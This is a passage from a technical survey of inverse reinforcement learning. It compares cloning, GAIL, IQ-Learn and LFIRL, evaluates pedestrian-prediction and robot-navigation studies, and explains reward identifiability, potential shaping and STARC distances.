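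They tried the same combination on pedestrians in an office, who tend to keep turning smoothly. The planner used a grid of 15 cm cells, and the cloned term used the angles between recent movements. After training on 20 paths, the combined model gave 20 new paths a higher probability than planning alone did. The test was small and covered only one office, but the combination suits walking because momentum determines a person's next step along the route set by their goal.

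### GAIL and IQ-Learn

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a discriminator, as AIRL does, but does not require a reusable reward. The policy acts in the environment throughout training, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. This avoids the main weakness of cloning, but it requires repeated reinforcement learning, and training is sometimes unstable. In theory, the finished discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which makes every action equally good, so it is useless as a reward.

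IQ-Learn learns a single Q-function instead of training two networks against each other. As in QVIRL, rearranging Bellman's equation gives the reward in terms of the Q-function, and under the maximum-entropy model the Q-function also determines the policy. IQ-Learn can therefore replace both the policy and the reward in the game above with expressions in Q.

Swamy and colleagues object that a Q-function contains information about the dynamics, which the program has to learn and then subtract to get the reward. If the demonstrations come from several places with different dynamics, it isn't clear that this would produce one consistent reward. In experiments in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, IQ-Learn trained unstably on some tasks and did worse than plain cloning on others. The suspected cause, according to the paper, is the random actions that the simulator introduced, since IQ-Learn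 has to account for randomness implicitly.

The table compares the direct methods with a typical two-stage method.

| | Data | Computation | New environment | What a designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | states and actions, covering most situations the robot will meet | one round of supervised training | policy may fail | actions |
| GAIL | demonstrations and a simulator | repeated policy training | policy may fail | actions |
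| IQ-Learn | demonstrations, simulator optional | one Q-function | Q-function depends on the old dynamics | actions and an implied reward |
| Two-stage IRL | demonstrations and a simulator or known dynamics | usually repeated planning | planner can start again | reward, if its form is simple |

In the last column, a reward's simple form matters more than its size. The Google Maps reward is huge, but most of its parameters each belong to a particular road segment, so an engineer can look up a strange value and trace it to its cause, such as the gate in Nottingham.

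### Computing the reward from a clone

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, reverse the usual order of the two stages. They train a policy first and compute the reward from it. Their policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting with random noise and refining it in small steps. Training it on demonstrations is a form of behaviour cloning. It also reveals the direction in which a small change would make an action more typical of the demonstrator. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is the direction in which the Q-function rises fastest:

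∇ₐ ln π(a | s) = (1/α) ∇ₐ Q_soft(s, a)

The method, LFIRL, fits a Q-function to these slopes. Slopes do not determine the overall level of Q in each state, so a second step chooses levels that keep the implied rewards small and give final states a value of zero. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q then gives the reward. LFIRL trains each network once and needs no new interaction with the environment. This follows a wider trend toward learning from fixed data. Of the five IRL methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in depth, the four from 2022 to 2024 use fixed data, while the one from 2016 learns by interacting with the environment.

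Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight other methods on six simulated tasks, giving each method the same number of demonstrations and training steps. The table shows training times for three of the tasks and the correlation between the learned and true rewards, averaged over all six. DRAIL and DIFO are recent variants of GAIL that use diffusion models.

| Method | Small maze (h) | Kitchen robot (h) | Hand turning a pen (h) | Correlation with true reward |
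|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.43 | 1.87 | 1.71 | 0.77 |
| AIRL | 1.38 | 9.55 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| DRAIL | 1.70 | 3.33 | 7.50 | 0.63 |
| DIFO | 2.47 | 7.40 | 10.83 | 0.68 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.88 | 13.72 | 14.88 | 0.53 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 9.76 | 18.42 | 18.52 | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues also report times for LFIRL when the diffusion policy is already trained. Subtracting these from the full LFIRL times gives the time needed to train the clone alone, which was 9 to 32 minutes per task. The established IRL and GAIL-type methods took 1.4 to 18.5 hours, so someone who only needs a policy for the same environment has a good reason to try cloning first.

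The GAIL variants did better than theory suggests. In theory, the discriminator ends up outputting ½ everywhere, and a constant output can't correlate with anything, but training probably stopped well short of that point. IQ-Learn did poorly here, although it scored well on the Atari games used by Bajgar and colleagues. Those games have a few discrete actions, whereas these tasks have continuous ones, for which IQ-Learn usually needs a separately trained policy.

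On the maze and kitchen tasks, Chen and colleagues also trained a new policy on LFIRL's finished reward, and it was among the best in most settings. This was a useful check because a new policy could have exploited errors in the reward. However, the policy acted in the same environment as the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test transfer, the main advantage claimed for rewards. LFIRL also got worse when the researchers removed half or three quarters of the demonstrations, since it learns the slopes from small changes to demonstrated actions. A pedestrian dataset with few close encounters would give it little evidence about the situations that matter.

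### The same choice in language models

Developers of language models face a version of this choice. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the dynamics add it to the text. Fine-tuning a model on answers written by people is behaviour cloning. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the quantity and quality of human demonstrations limit this training, while a model that trains on a reward can try other answers and may surpass the people it learned from. Inferring a reward from the written answers would be IRL in the usual sense. More commonly, developers ask people, or another AI model, which of two answers is better and fit a reward to those comparisons. InstructGPT is an early example.

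Transfer to new dynamics, a main argument for learning a reward, matters less in language modelling because adding a word to a text works the same way everywhere. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore names language modelling as a case where methods like IQ-Learn can perform well. A stronger reason to learn a reward here is to go beyond the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as models that reached impressive reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning. Errors in the reward can still be exploited, because generating thousands of answers and learning from the highest-scoring ones tends to pick out those errors, just as the route planner's search does.

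## Judging the result on recorded pedestrians and real robots

Researchers test rewards inferred from walking in two main ways. They compare predicted paths with the paths people took, or they let a robot use the reward among real pedestrians. Most published numbers come from comparing paths, so they measure how well a model predicts walking, which is weak evidence that its reward is right.

### Changed rooms and scenes from video

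Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, used maximum-entropy IRL to predict where a person would walk next. Their method infers a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes it as a weighted sum of features of the environment, such as obstacles. Because the weights belong to features and not to places on a map, the program only has to recompute the features if someone moves a table. A model that stored the usual routes would still predict paths through the table's new position. Ziebart and colleagues therefore present the cost function as usable after physical changes to a room, and even in entirely different environments.

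Ziebart and colleagues also used the predictions to steer a robot, with a planner that balances the time to the goal against disruption to pedestrians. This requires a probability for each place a person might go. Suppose someone approaching a junction has a 70% chance of turning left, and the robot's quickest route crosses the right-hand branch. A planner that considers only the most likely path finds no conflict, while one that uses the whole distribution allows for a 30% chance of getting in the way. They report a measured improvement from their approach, but a cost function built from obstacles does not represent how people make room for each other.

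Kitani and colleagues (2012) took their features from video. According to Kretzschmar and colleagues, Kitani's group used maximum-entropy IRL to infer pedestrians' preferences for physical parts of a scene, such as pavements, and predicted paths on a grid. Computer vision can label a pavement in a street where nobody has recorded pedestrians, so the inferred preferences could in principle be used there too. The labels are another source of error, though, because if the software mistakes a cycle lane for pavement, people who avoid the lane will seem to care less about walking on pavements than they do.

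### Everyone's paths at once

Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled smooth paths for everyone in an encounter. Write x for the full set of paths and ψ for the pattern of who passes whom, and on which side. The model has two levels, each with its own features f and weights θ:

P(ψ) ∝ exp(−θ₁ · f₁(ψ))

p(x | ψ) ∝ exp(−θ₂ · f₂(x))

The first level covers the choice of pattern, and the second covers the variation in speed, acceleration and distance among paths that share one.

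Fitting the weights requires the average features under the second distribution, which has too many dimensions to tabulate. Kretzschmar and colleagues estimated these averages with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats the current set of paths like a ball on a landscape where lower ground represents more probable paths. The program gives the ball a random push, lets it roll for a while, and accepts or rejects its new position. Because the slope guides each move, the sampler mostly draws plausible paths. An earlier method by Kuderer and colleagues used only the most likely path for each pattern, which underestimated the averages and produced a model that favoured patterns people rarely choose.

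One of the two test datasets came from an hour of motion capture in an area of about 11 × 8 metres. Four people read and memorised newspaper articles at numbered positions, which kept their minds off walking, and moved to the next position at a signal. The other dataset was a 12-minute recording of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. Together the datasets contain 152 encounters. In five-fold cross-validation, the joint model predicted positions more accurately than a social-force model, Kuderer's method and reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which agents share the work of avoiding each other. All four methods used each walker's last recorded position as the target. The comparison did not include a straight-line forecast.

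Kretzschmar and colleagues also ran a Turing test. Ten people each watched 40 animations, drawn equally from real recordings and three models, and judged whether each showed human behaviour.

| Source of the paths | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Joint model | 68% |
| Kuderer's method | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The joint model did significantly better than the other two, but it is less clear whether viewers could tell its paths from real ones. With 100 judgements per source, the 11-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 23 percentage points, if the judgements are independent.

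They then put the model on a robotic wheelchair in an office. The wheelchair planned about 10 seconds ahead and updated its plan five times a second. In one run, the model predicted that an oncoming pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but the pedestrian insisted on the other, so the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way. In another, two people walking side by side blocked the corridor. The wheelchair kept going because the model predicted that they would make room, and they did.

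The navigation results come from a simulation. The researchers recorded two people avoiding a third in a hallway, then let a planner control the third person while the other two repeated their recorded paths. They compared the joint model with A*, a standard route search, run here assuming that pedestrians would keep a constant velocity.

| Planner | Smallest distance to a pedestrian (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Time steps spent blocked |
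|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0% |
| A*, planned distance at least 0.2 m | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1% |
| A*, planned distance at least 0.8 m | 0.38 | 0.27 | 60% |

With a small safety distance, A* came too close to people, and with a large one it often found no path at all. But the test favours the joint model, which relies on people to cooperate. The two recorded people had already stepped aside for a real person, and they did so again in every run, whatever the planner did.

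### Anticipating a collision

Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, argue that people regulate how close they will soon be to others, not just how close they are now. Their cost function has four features: acceleration, departure from a preferred velocity, closeness to others, and anticipated collisions. The collision term is roughly 1/τ², where τ is the time in seconds until two people would collide at their present velocities, and it fades to zero when they are no longer on a collision course. Its value is about 0.06 for a collision four seconds away and 1 for a collision one second away. Friends walking side by side add almost nothing to this term, whereas a penalty on distance alone would count against them at every step.

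Gonon and Billard used one shared cost function for all the walkers and assumed that each recording was only locally optimal, which reduced the computation needed for training. Learning the weights took 4 to 7 minutes on 22 excerpts of 4.8 seconds each, recorded in a shopping-centre corridor for the DIAMOR dataset. One version of the cost function penalises the square of acceleration, and the other penalises its magnitude.

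They counted a collision whenever two people's centres came within 0.4 metres of each other.

| Excerpts | Recorded people | Squared acceleration | Plain acceleration | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOR, training (22) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DIAMOR, test (21) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ETH (99) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 38 |

Both versions also predicted positions in ETH more accurately on average than constant velocity did. For the first four seconds, they were also more accurate than the method of Kretzschmar and colleagues. After that, the older method would probably have done better, because it is given each walker's endpoint, so its predicted path must eventually return to the real one.

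Gonon and Billard's own models received some information about the future too. For each walker in ETH, the researchers chose the goal that the person mostly faced during the second half of the track and took the preferred speed from the whole track. The constant-velocity forecast received only the starting position and velocity, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the learned weights.

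The robot trials were more realistic than those in the office because the pedestrians had not been told about the experiment. A robotic wheelchair made five trips of about 15 metres along a usually busy university corridor, averaging 0.82 metres per second, while a supervisor stood ready to stop it. It completed four trips. The supervisor intervened on the other when the wheelchair tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom had not seen it.

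Gonon and Billard attribute this failure to several problems: the wheelchair misjudged the velocity of someone standing still and followed its planned path imprecisely, the collision feature was inaccurate at short distances, and the model's assumption that the person would cooperate was wrong. Across the trials, the wheelchair's plan sometimes switched back and forth between passing on the left and on the right. Pedestrians generally adapted more to the wheelchair than it did to them, which partly explains why four trips were uninterrupted.

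### A straight line as a baseline

The constant-velocity forecast is hard to beat on position error, even though it caused 38 collisions in ETH. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) takes a walker's last two positions and repeats the step between them 12 times. The forecast needs no training or information about other people. On the standard ETH and UCY test, its average ADE was 0.39 metres and its average FDE was 0.83 metres. SR-LSTM, a neural network that models interactions between pedestrians, had errors of 0.45 and 0.94 metres.

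To compare the forecast with methods that report the best of 20 predictions, Schöller and colleagues added random changes of direction with a standard deviation of 25°. The resulting errors were 0.28 and 0.56 metres, compared with 0.32 and 0.60 metres for Social GAN, a widely used neural predictor.

This is partly because the networks learned which directions people walked in the training scenes. Most paths run vertically across the picture in the Hotel scene and horizontally in the other four. A basic recurrent network trained on those four had an ADE of 2.91 metres on Hotel, against 0.27 for the straight-line prediction. Schöller and colleagues also found that a longer history of the walker's motion barely improved predictions, and that neighbours usually had little influence on a walker's path. If so, these recordings also contain little evidence about how much people dislike being close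 to each other.

Their test included some walkers with as few as two future positions to predict, which probably lowered the errors somewhat, so comparisons with other papers are approximate. Robotics researchers still use the constant-velocity assumption. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses it to predict the motion of pedestrians who walk along straight paths.

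### Did the Speedway walkers meet?

Chandra and colleagues tested IRL on the denser interactions that are rare in ETH and UCY. They gave each walker separate weights on the distance to the goal, the distance to other people and the effort of moving. The algorithm adjusts one walker's weights to bring the predicted features closer to the recorded ones, then recomputes the paths with a game solver. It does the same for the next walker and repeats until the weights settle.

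The solver depends on the curvature of the cost function around the current paths. Because people mostly walk straight at a steady speed, this curvature is close to zero and the calculation can fail. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the matrix that describes the randomness in each walker's actions, but this makes the model of the walkers' behaviour less accurate.

On Speedway, their method had an ADE of 0.26 metres and an FDE of 0.60 metres, 35% and 25% lower than the 0.40 and 0.80 for single-agent maximum entropy. The abstract describes the improvement on Speedway as more than twofold, but the results show a gain of that size only on ETH and UCY. Two neural predictors, Trajectron++ and Expert-Goals, came closer to their method on Speedway than single-agent maximum entropy did, with ADE/FDE of 0.29/0.75 and 0.29/0.69 metres.

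The way Chandra and colleagues built the test is a bigger problem. After processing the recordings, they had 20 trajectories, five in each of four directions. They made each test case by combining three trajectories from different directions. There are four ways to choose the three directions, and each gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, for a total of 500.

The 500 cases could all be real encounters only if all 20 people crossed the intersection together. The researchers recorded at busy times, such as between classes, but do not report when each person crossed or whether the people in a case were present at the same time. If people had crossed in separate groups of three, at most six of the 500 cases would be real encounters.

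This matters because people who never met cannot have made room for each other. In an artificial case, one walker may step aside for somebody who is missing from the case, while two others cross paths without appearing to notice each other. A method that infers from such cases how close people like to be to each other is partly fitting coincidences. The time stamps in the original recordings would show how many of the encounters took place.

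A second doubt is that the training and test data may overlap. Chandra and colleagues split the data 60–40, and each trajectory appears in 75 of the 500 cases. If they divided the cases at random, almost every walker in the test data also appeared in the training data. The neural predictors would have had the same advantage, so the ranking might not change if each walker appeared in only one set, but all the errors would probably rise. Without a constant-velocity score for Speedway, it is also hard to know whether 0.26 metres is a good result there.

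### Scores on ETH and UCY

For a broader comparison, the table gives ADE in metres for each of the five standard test scenes, followed by both averages over the five. Chandra and colleagues' published averages differ slightly because they include Speedway for the methods tested on it.

| Method | ETH | Hotel | Univ | Zara1 | Zara2 | Average ADE | Average FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
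| Constant velocity, best of 20 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Sukup and colleagues, with PPO | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| Single-agent maximum entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| Multi-agent maximum entropy | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

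Chandra and colleagues rank their method third, behind Trajectron++ and Expert-Goals. On the five scenes alone, it comes fifth on ADE and narrowly first on FDE among the nine methods they also tested on Speedway. It differs from Expert-Goals by about 3 cm in ADE and less than 1 cm in FDE. An IRL method can therefore learn an explicit reward and predict about as accurately as strong neural networks, which is an achievement for IRL.

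The exact ranking means little because the comparison mixes different kinds of score. SoPhie's published errors are the best of 20 predictions, according to Schöller and colleagues, while SR-LSTM makes a single prediction. The best neural predictors probably also report the best of 20, so the fairer baseline for them is 0.28 metres, which Expert-Goals improves on by about 0.09 metres.

In four of the five scenes, single-agent maximum entropy predicted where pedestrians went less accurately than the constant-velocity forecast, which has no weights. That is a reason for caution in treating the learned weights as evidence of what pedestrians want.

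Sukup and colleagues fixed their reward in advance instead of learning it, and their network also did worse than the straight line. Even after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, its error was higher in every scene and about twice as high in Hotel, where PPO had improved it most. However, the paper's appendix defines ADE using squared distances. If the researchers calculated it that way, their figures are in square metres and do not belong in the same table as the others.

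Their reward penalises squared distance from the real path, so it also favours averaging over different behaviours, as cloning can. If half the walkers pass a standing group one metre to the left of its centre and half one metre to the right, predicting a path straight through the group gives a squared error of 1 every time, while always predicting the left-hand path gives an average of 2.

### Why a small error does not confirm a reward

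The constant-velocity forecast does not model pedestrians' preferences, so its success shows that accurate predictions do not require a correct reward. A walker's current velocity is enough to predict most of their path over 4.8 seconds. If a method also receives the true endpoint, as in Kretzschmar and colleagues' tests, its predictions depend even less on the reward.

Averaging over all walkers can hide errors in the part of the reward that matters. Suppose 95 of 100 test walkers meet nobody and five have to get round a group. One model, which has no penalty for close passes, is off by 0.30 metres for the first 95 and 1.30 metres for the other five, so its ADE is 0.35 metres. A second model has the correct penalty but estimates everyone's speed slightly less well, and is off by 0.36 metres for all 100. The first model has the lower ADE, although a robot that maximised its reward would walk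 straight through the group.

Gonon and Billard's two cost functions make similar predictions with very different weights. On a common scale, the version with squared acceleration gives a departure from the preferred velocity 2.8 times the weight of an anticipated collision. In the version with plain acceleration, the ratio is 11.4. Both beat constant velocity on ETH, where the squared-acceleration version was more accurate at short range and the other at long range. The two would give an architect quite different estimates of how much inconvenience people accept to avoid a collision.

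A correct reward can also produce large errors. If a pedestrian changes their mind about which exit to take, the predicted endpoint may be several metres from the real one, even if the model captures their dislike of close passes exactly.

### Better checks

A more direct test of a reward is to change the layout so that plausible rewards predict different behaviour. In the new scene from the walking example, the fitted weights (w₂/w₁ = 1.64) predict that 79% of people will walk four extra metres to avoid three close passes. With the same penalty per metre and a ratio of 1.2, the prediction falls to 36%. Filming 100 people there would easily distinguish the two ratios. *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* has a related aim, using IRL to learn from one intersection and predict movement at another that was not in the training data. A new location tests a reward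 best if it also presents people with a different trade-off.

The test is also harder when the model isn't told where people are going. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) measured how often a model's predicted destinations included the one the walker reached. A model that groups similar recorded paths succeeded 95% of the time and a constant-velocity model 39%, so constant velocity is a much weaker baseline for predicting destinations than for predicting the next five seconds. This measure favours models that predict many destinations at once. The path-clustering model has no reward function, so an IRL method would need to outperform it before its success counted as evidence for the reward it recovered.

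Collision counts reveal failures that average position errors don't, such as the constant-velocity forecast's 38 collisions in ETH. The designer of a delivery robot wants no collisions, but a simulation of people should match the recorded number, provided the recorded collisions are real and not tracking errors. A hand-written avoidance rule can also reduce collisions to zero, so comparing the whole range of passing distances with those of real pedestrians would be more informative.

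Human ratings can detect unnatural behaviour that neither measure captures. But the viewers in the Turing test watched animated paths, and someone a wheelchair has just passed in a corridor may judge its behaviour differently. Looking human also does little to narrow down the reward function, since a robot could pass people at a believable distance under several different penalties for closeness.

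Robot trials test the whole system under real conditions and are most informative when researchers report failure rates at known crowd densities. Trautman, whose method has steered a robot through a crowded cafeteria, compared planners in crowds approaching one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did. A planner based on the Dynamic Window Approach, the standard method in Kim and Pineau's wheelchair tests, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

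Estimating rates like these precisely requires many runs. One intervention in five trips, as in Gonon and Billard's trials, is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot needs help on fewer than 1% of trips would take about 300 trips without an intervention. To isolate the effect of the learned reward, researchers would also need matching runs with hand-tuned weights, as with Kim and Pineau's wheelchair.

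## When several rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose that all 100 walkers in the three-path example take path B. If they act optimally, any ratio w₂/w₁ between 1 and 2 explains their choice. Now apply those ratios to the new scene, where the direct path takes 10 metres and 3 close passes and the detour takes 14 metres and none. The direct path has the smaller penalty when

10w₁ + 3w₂ < 14w₁, so w₂/w₁ < 4/3

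A robot with a ratio of 1.1 therefore walks straight past the group, while one with a ratio of 1.9 goes round it, even though both rewards fit the recordings perfectly.

Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data on an agent's behaviour would determine its reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a minimal example in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Either explanation is enough to imitate the agent in the same environment, but the difference matters in a new one, because an agent that dislikes A would leave it for almost anywhere.

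Noisy behaviour contains more information about the reward than noise-free behaviour. The maximum-entropy model fixed the ratio at 1.64 from the original mix of paths. But that example has only one choice. Over a walk of many steps, some differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour, whether or not it is noisy.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

The simplest change that leaves an optimal agent's behaviour the same is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. If that number is greater than 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β would choose high-reward actions more consistently. Its behaviour therefore reveals the scale of the rewards when β is known, but researchers rarely know a pedestrian's β.

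Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward of each transition to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

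For example, suppose a pedestrian can reach an exit directly or through an arcade. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 100 in the arcade and zero everywhere else. Shaping adds 90 for entering the arcade and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, that penalty is 90, so the two terms cancel. A reward under which people like entering arcades and dislike leaving them therefore explains the same walks as one under which they are indifferent to arcades.

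The remaining change shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. This doesn't affect behaviour, because an agent choosing an action responds only to the average. Suppose a walker steps towards a gap in a crowd, and the gap stays open half the time. A reward of 1 whether the gap stays open or closes produces the same behaviour as a reward of 100 if it stays open and −98 if it closes, since both average 1. Skalse and Abate call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. If an outcome never happens where the demonstrator walks, its reward can be any number without affecting behaviour there.

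### What each demonstrator model leaves open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour under the three standard demonstrator models. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour both determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Two rewards that differ in any other way produce different behaviour, so enough data would distinguish them.

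For the maximum-entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward of the form R(s, a) that fits a known policy:

R(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the soft value function that goes with R. Setting v to zero everywhere gives R = α ln π(a | s). Under that reward the walker has no destination and takes each step for its own sake, but still walks the same way as someone heading for a train. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones.

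Counting the unknowns confirms the result. A grid of 3,600 cells with five moves per cell has 18,000 unknown rewards. The policy gives four independent probabilities per cell, since the five must add up to 1, or 14,400 in total. That leaves 3,600 free numbers, one value of v for each cell.

This ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used in the same environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A robot that learns from Boltzmann-rational pedestrians and works in the same station with the same dynamics can therefore use any reward that fits their behaviour. This assumes that the pedestrians are Boltzmann-rational, which the next section examines.

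Optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward, because it shows which action is best in each state but not how much worse the others are. On the grid, each of the 14,400 inferior moves can be worse than the best move by any positive amount, and each of the 3,600 state values can be any number. The rewards that fit the behaviour all have the same optimal policies, as long as the observer sees every optimal action, including ties. But they can rank the other policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

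The ranking of the other paths matters once the best one is unavailable. Suppose builders close path B. With w₁ = 1, path A has a penalty of 10 + 2w₂ and path C a penalty of 13, so a w₂/w₁ ratio of 1.1 favours A and a ratio of 1.9 favours C. The recordings of 100 people on path B don't help us choose between these ratios.

### Even small changes can reverse the advice

The gap in the crowd shows what happens when the dynamics change. Suppose the gap now stays open 60% of the time.

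| Reward if open, if closed | Average at 50/50 | Average at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, −98 | 1 | 20.8 |

If waiting is worth 5, both rewards recommend waiting at even odds, but at 60/40 the second recommends going for the gap.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which two equivalent rewards lead to opposite behaviour when the environment changes. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right ends up directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other moves slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward transitions, while another gives −1 for going directly right and 2 for each of the diagonals, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for transitions to the left and give zero for going straight up or down. Every move therefore has the same expected reward under both, so the two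 are equivalent on this grid. If the floor dries and the agent always moves where it intends, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect on shaped rewards. In the arcade, the bonus of 90 and the later penalty of 100 cancel only at γ = 0.9. At 0.99 the penalty is worth 99 on entry, so the arcade becomes 9 units worse than it should be. At 0.8 it becomes 10 units better. The error is the difference between the discount factors times the potential, so if the potential is 10,000, even a change from 0.9 to 0.901 produces an error of 10. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, designers tend to choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily, and a robot's discount factor is unlikely to match the pedestrians'.

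Skalse and Abate generalise from examples like these. If a demonstrator model predicts the same behaviour before and after redistribution, then after any change in the dynamics, however small, even in a single state, a reward that fits the behaviour may no longer have the same optimal policies as the true one. If the model predicts the same behaviour before and after shaping, this also holds for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect where the agent goes in at least one state. Both results apply to all three standard models.

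These worst-case results show that some reward fits the recordings and fails badly elsewhere, though not that a learning algorithm is likely to find it. It would be unusual for a pedestrian to value getting through a gap at 100 and being blocked at −98, yet show no sign of it at even odds. Researchers can reasonably exclude such rewards, but the recordings fit both these and more ordinary rewards, so confidence that the learned reward will transfer then comes partly from the researchers' assumption.

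### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To say how badly a reward fails, researchers need a measure of how different two rewards are. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, both because rewards can differ in scale and because rewards with similar values, such as 0.001R and −0.001R, can rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues introduced a better measure in 2021, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It does not depend on the dynamics, and a small EPIC distance puts an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by using one reward in place of the other. Skalse and Abate propose a family of measures called STARC, for standardised reward comparison, which do take the dynamics into account. Computing a STARC distance takes three steps:

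1. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping and redistribution. One suitable form is the advantage of each action under a fixed reference policy π, which is the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s) over the possible next states.
2. Divide the result by its size, to remove scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example as half the straight-line distance, which always lies between 0 and 1.

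The three-path example has a single choice, so if the reference policy picks each path equally often, the first step just subtracts the average reward. The table compares ratios of 1.1 and 1.9, with w₁ = 1.

| Path | Reward, ratio 1.1 | Standardised | Reward, ratio 1.9 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.2 | 0.33 | −13.8 | −0.81 |
| B | −12.1 | 0.48 | −12.9 | 0.48 |
| C | −13.0 | −0.81 | −13.0 | 0.33 |

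The distance is 0.81. This is large for two rewards that rank the same path first, and it arises because they rank the other two paths in opposite orders. In the new scene, which has only the direct path and the detour, the rewards are exact opposites and the distance is 1.

A STARC distance limits regret, the reward lost by following the wrong reward's advice. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected total under the true reward R₁ and the learned reward R₂. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

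J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left-hand side is what an agent actually loses by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, d is the distance, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards.

Suppose the true ratio is 1.9 and the learned one is 1.1. Path A scores higher than path C under the learned reward, so a designer might switch a robot from C to A. Under the true reward, this switch loses 0.8 out of a possible 0.9. A designer who chooses path B, which scores highest under the learned reward, loses nothing. The bound has to cover every switch that increases the learned reward, including partial improvements, so it can overstate the loss for a robot that fully optimises the learned reward.

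Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound, showing that at least one recommended switch must lose an amount proportional to the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

This makes the transfer results more precise. For any behaviour that a standard model can produce, and any change in the dynamics or the discount factor, some pairs of rewards that explain the behaviour have a STARC distance of 1, the maximum, after the change. The learned reward can therefore be badly wrong even in a slightly different station. Like the inverse learning error, a STARC distance requires the true reward, so researchers cannot use it to check a reward learned from real pedestrians.

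### Watching in more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations in several environments. If all 100 people in the new scene take the detour, the ratio must be at least 4/3, which narrows the range from 1–2 to 1.33–2.

Cao and colleagues show that under the maximum-entropy model two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Their formula must give the same reward in both, so

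α ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = α ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

On the grid, this gives 18,000 equations for 7,200 unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂ in each cell. The system is overdetermined unless many of the equations are redundant.

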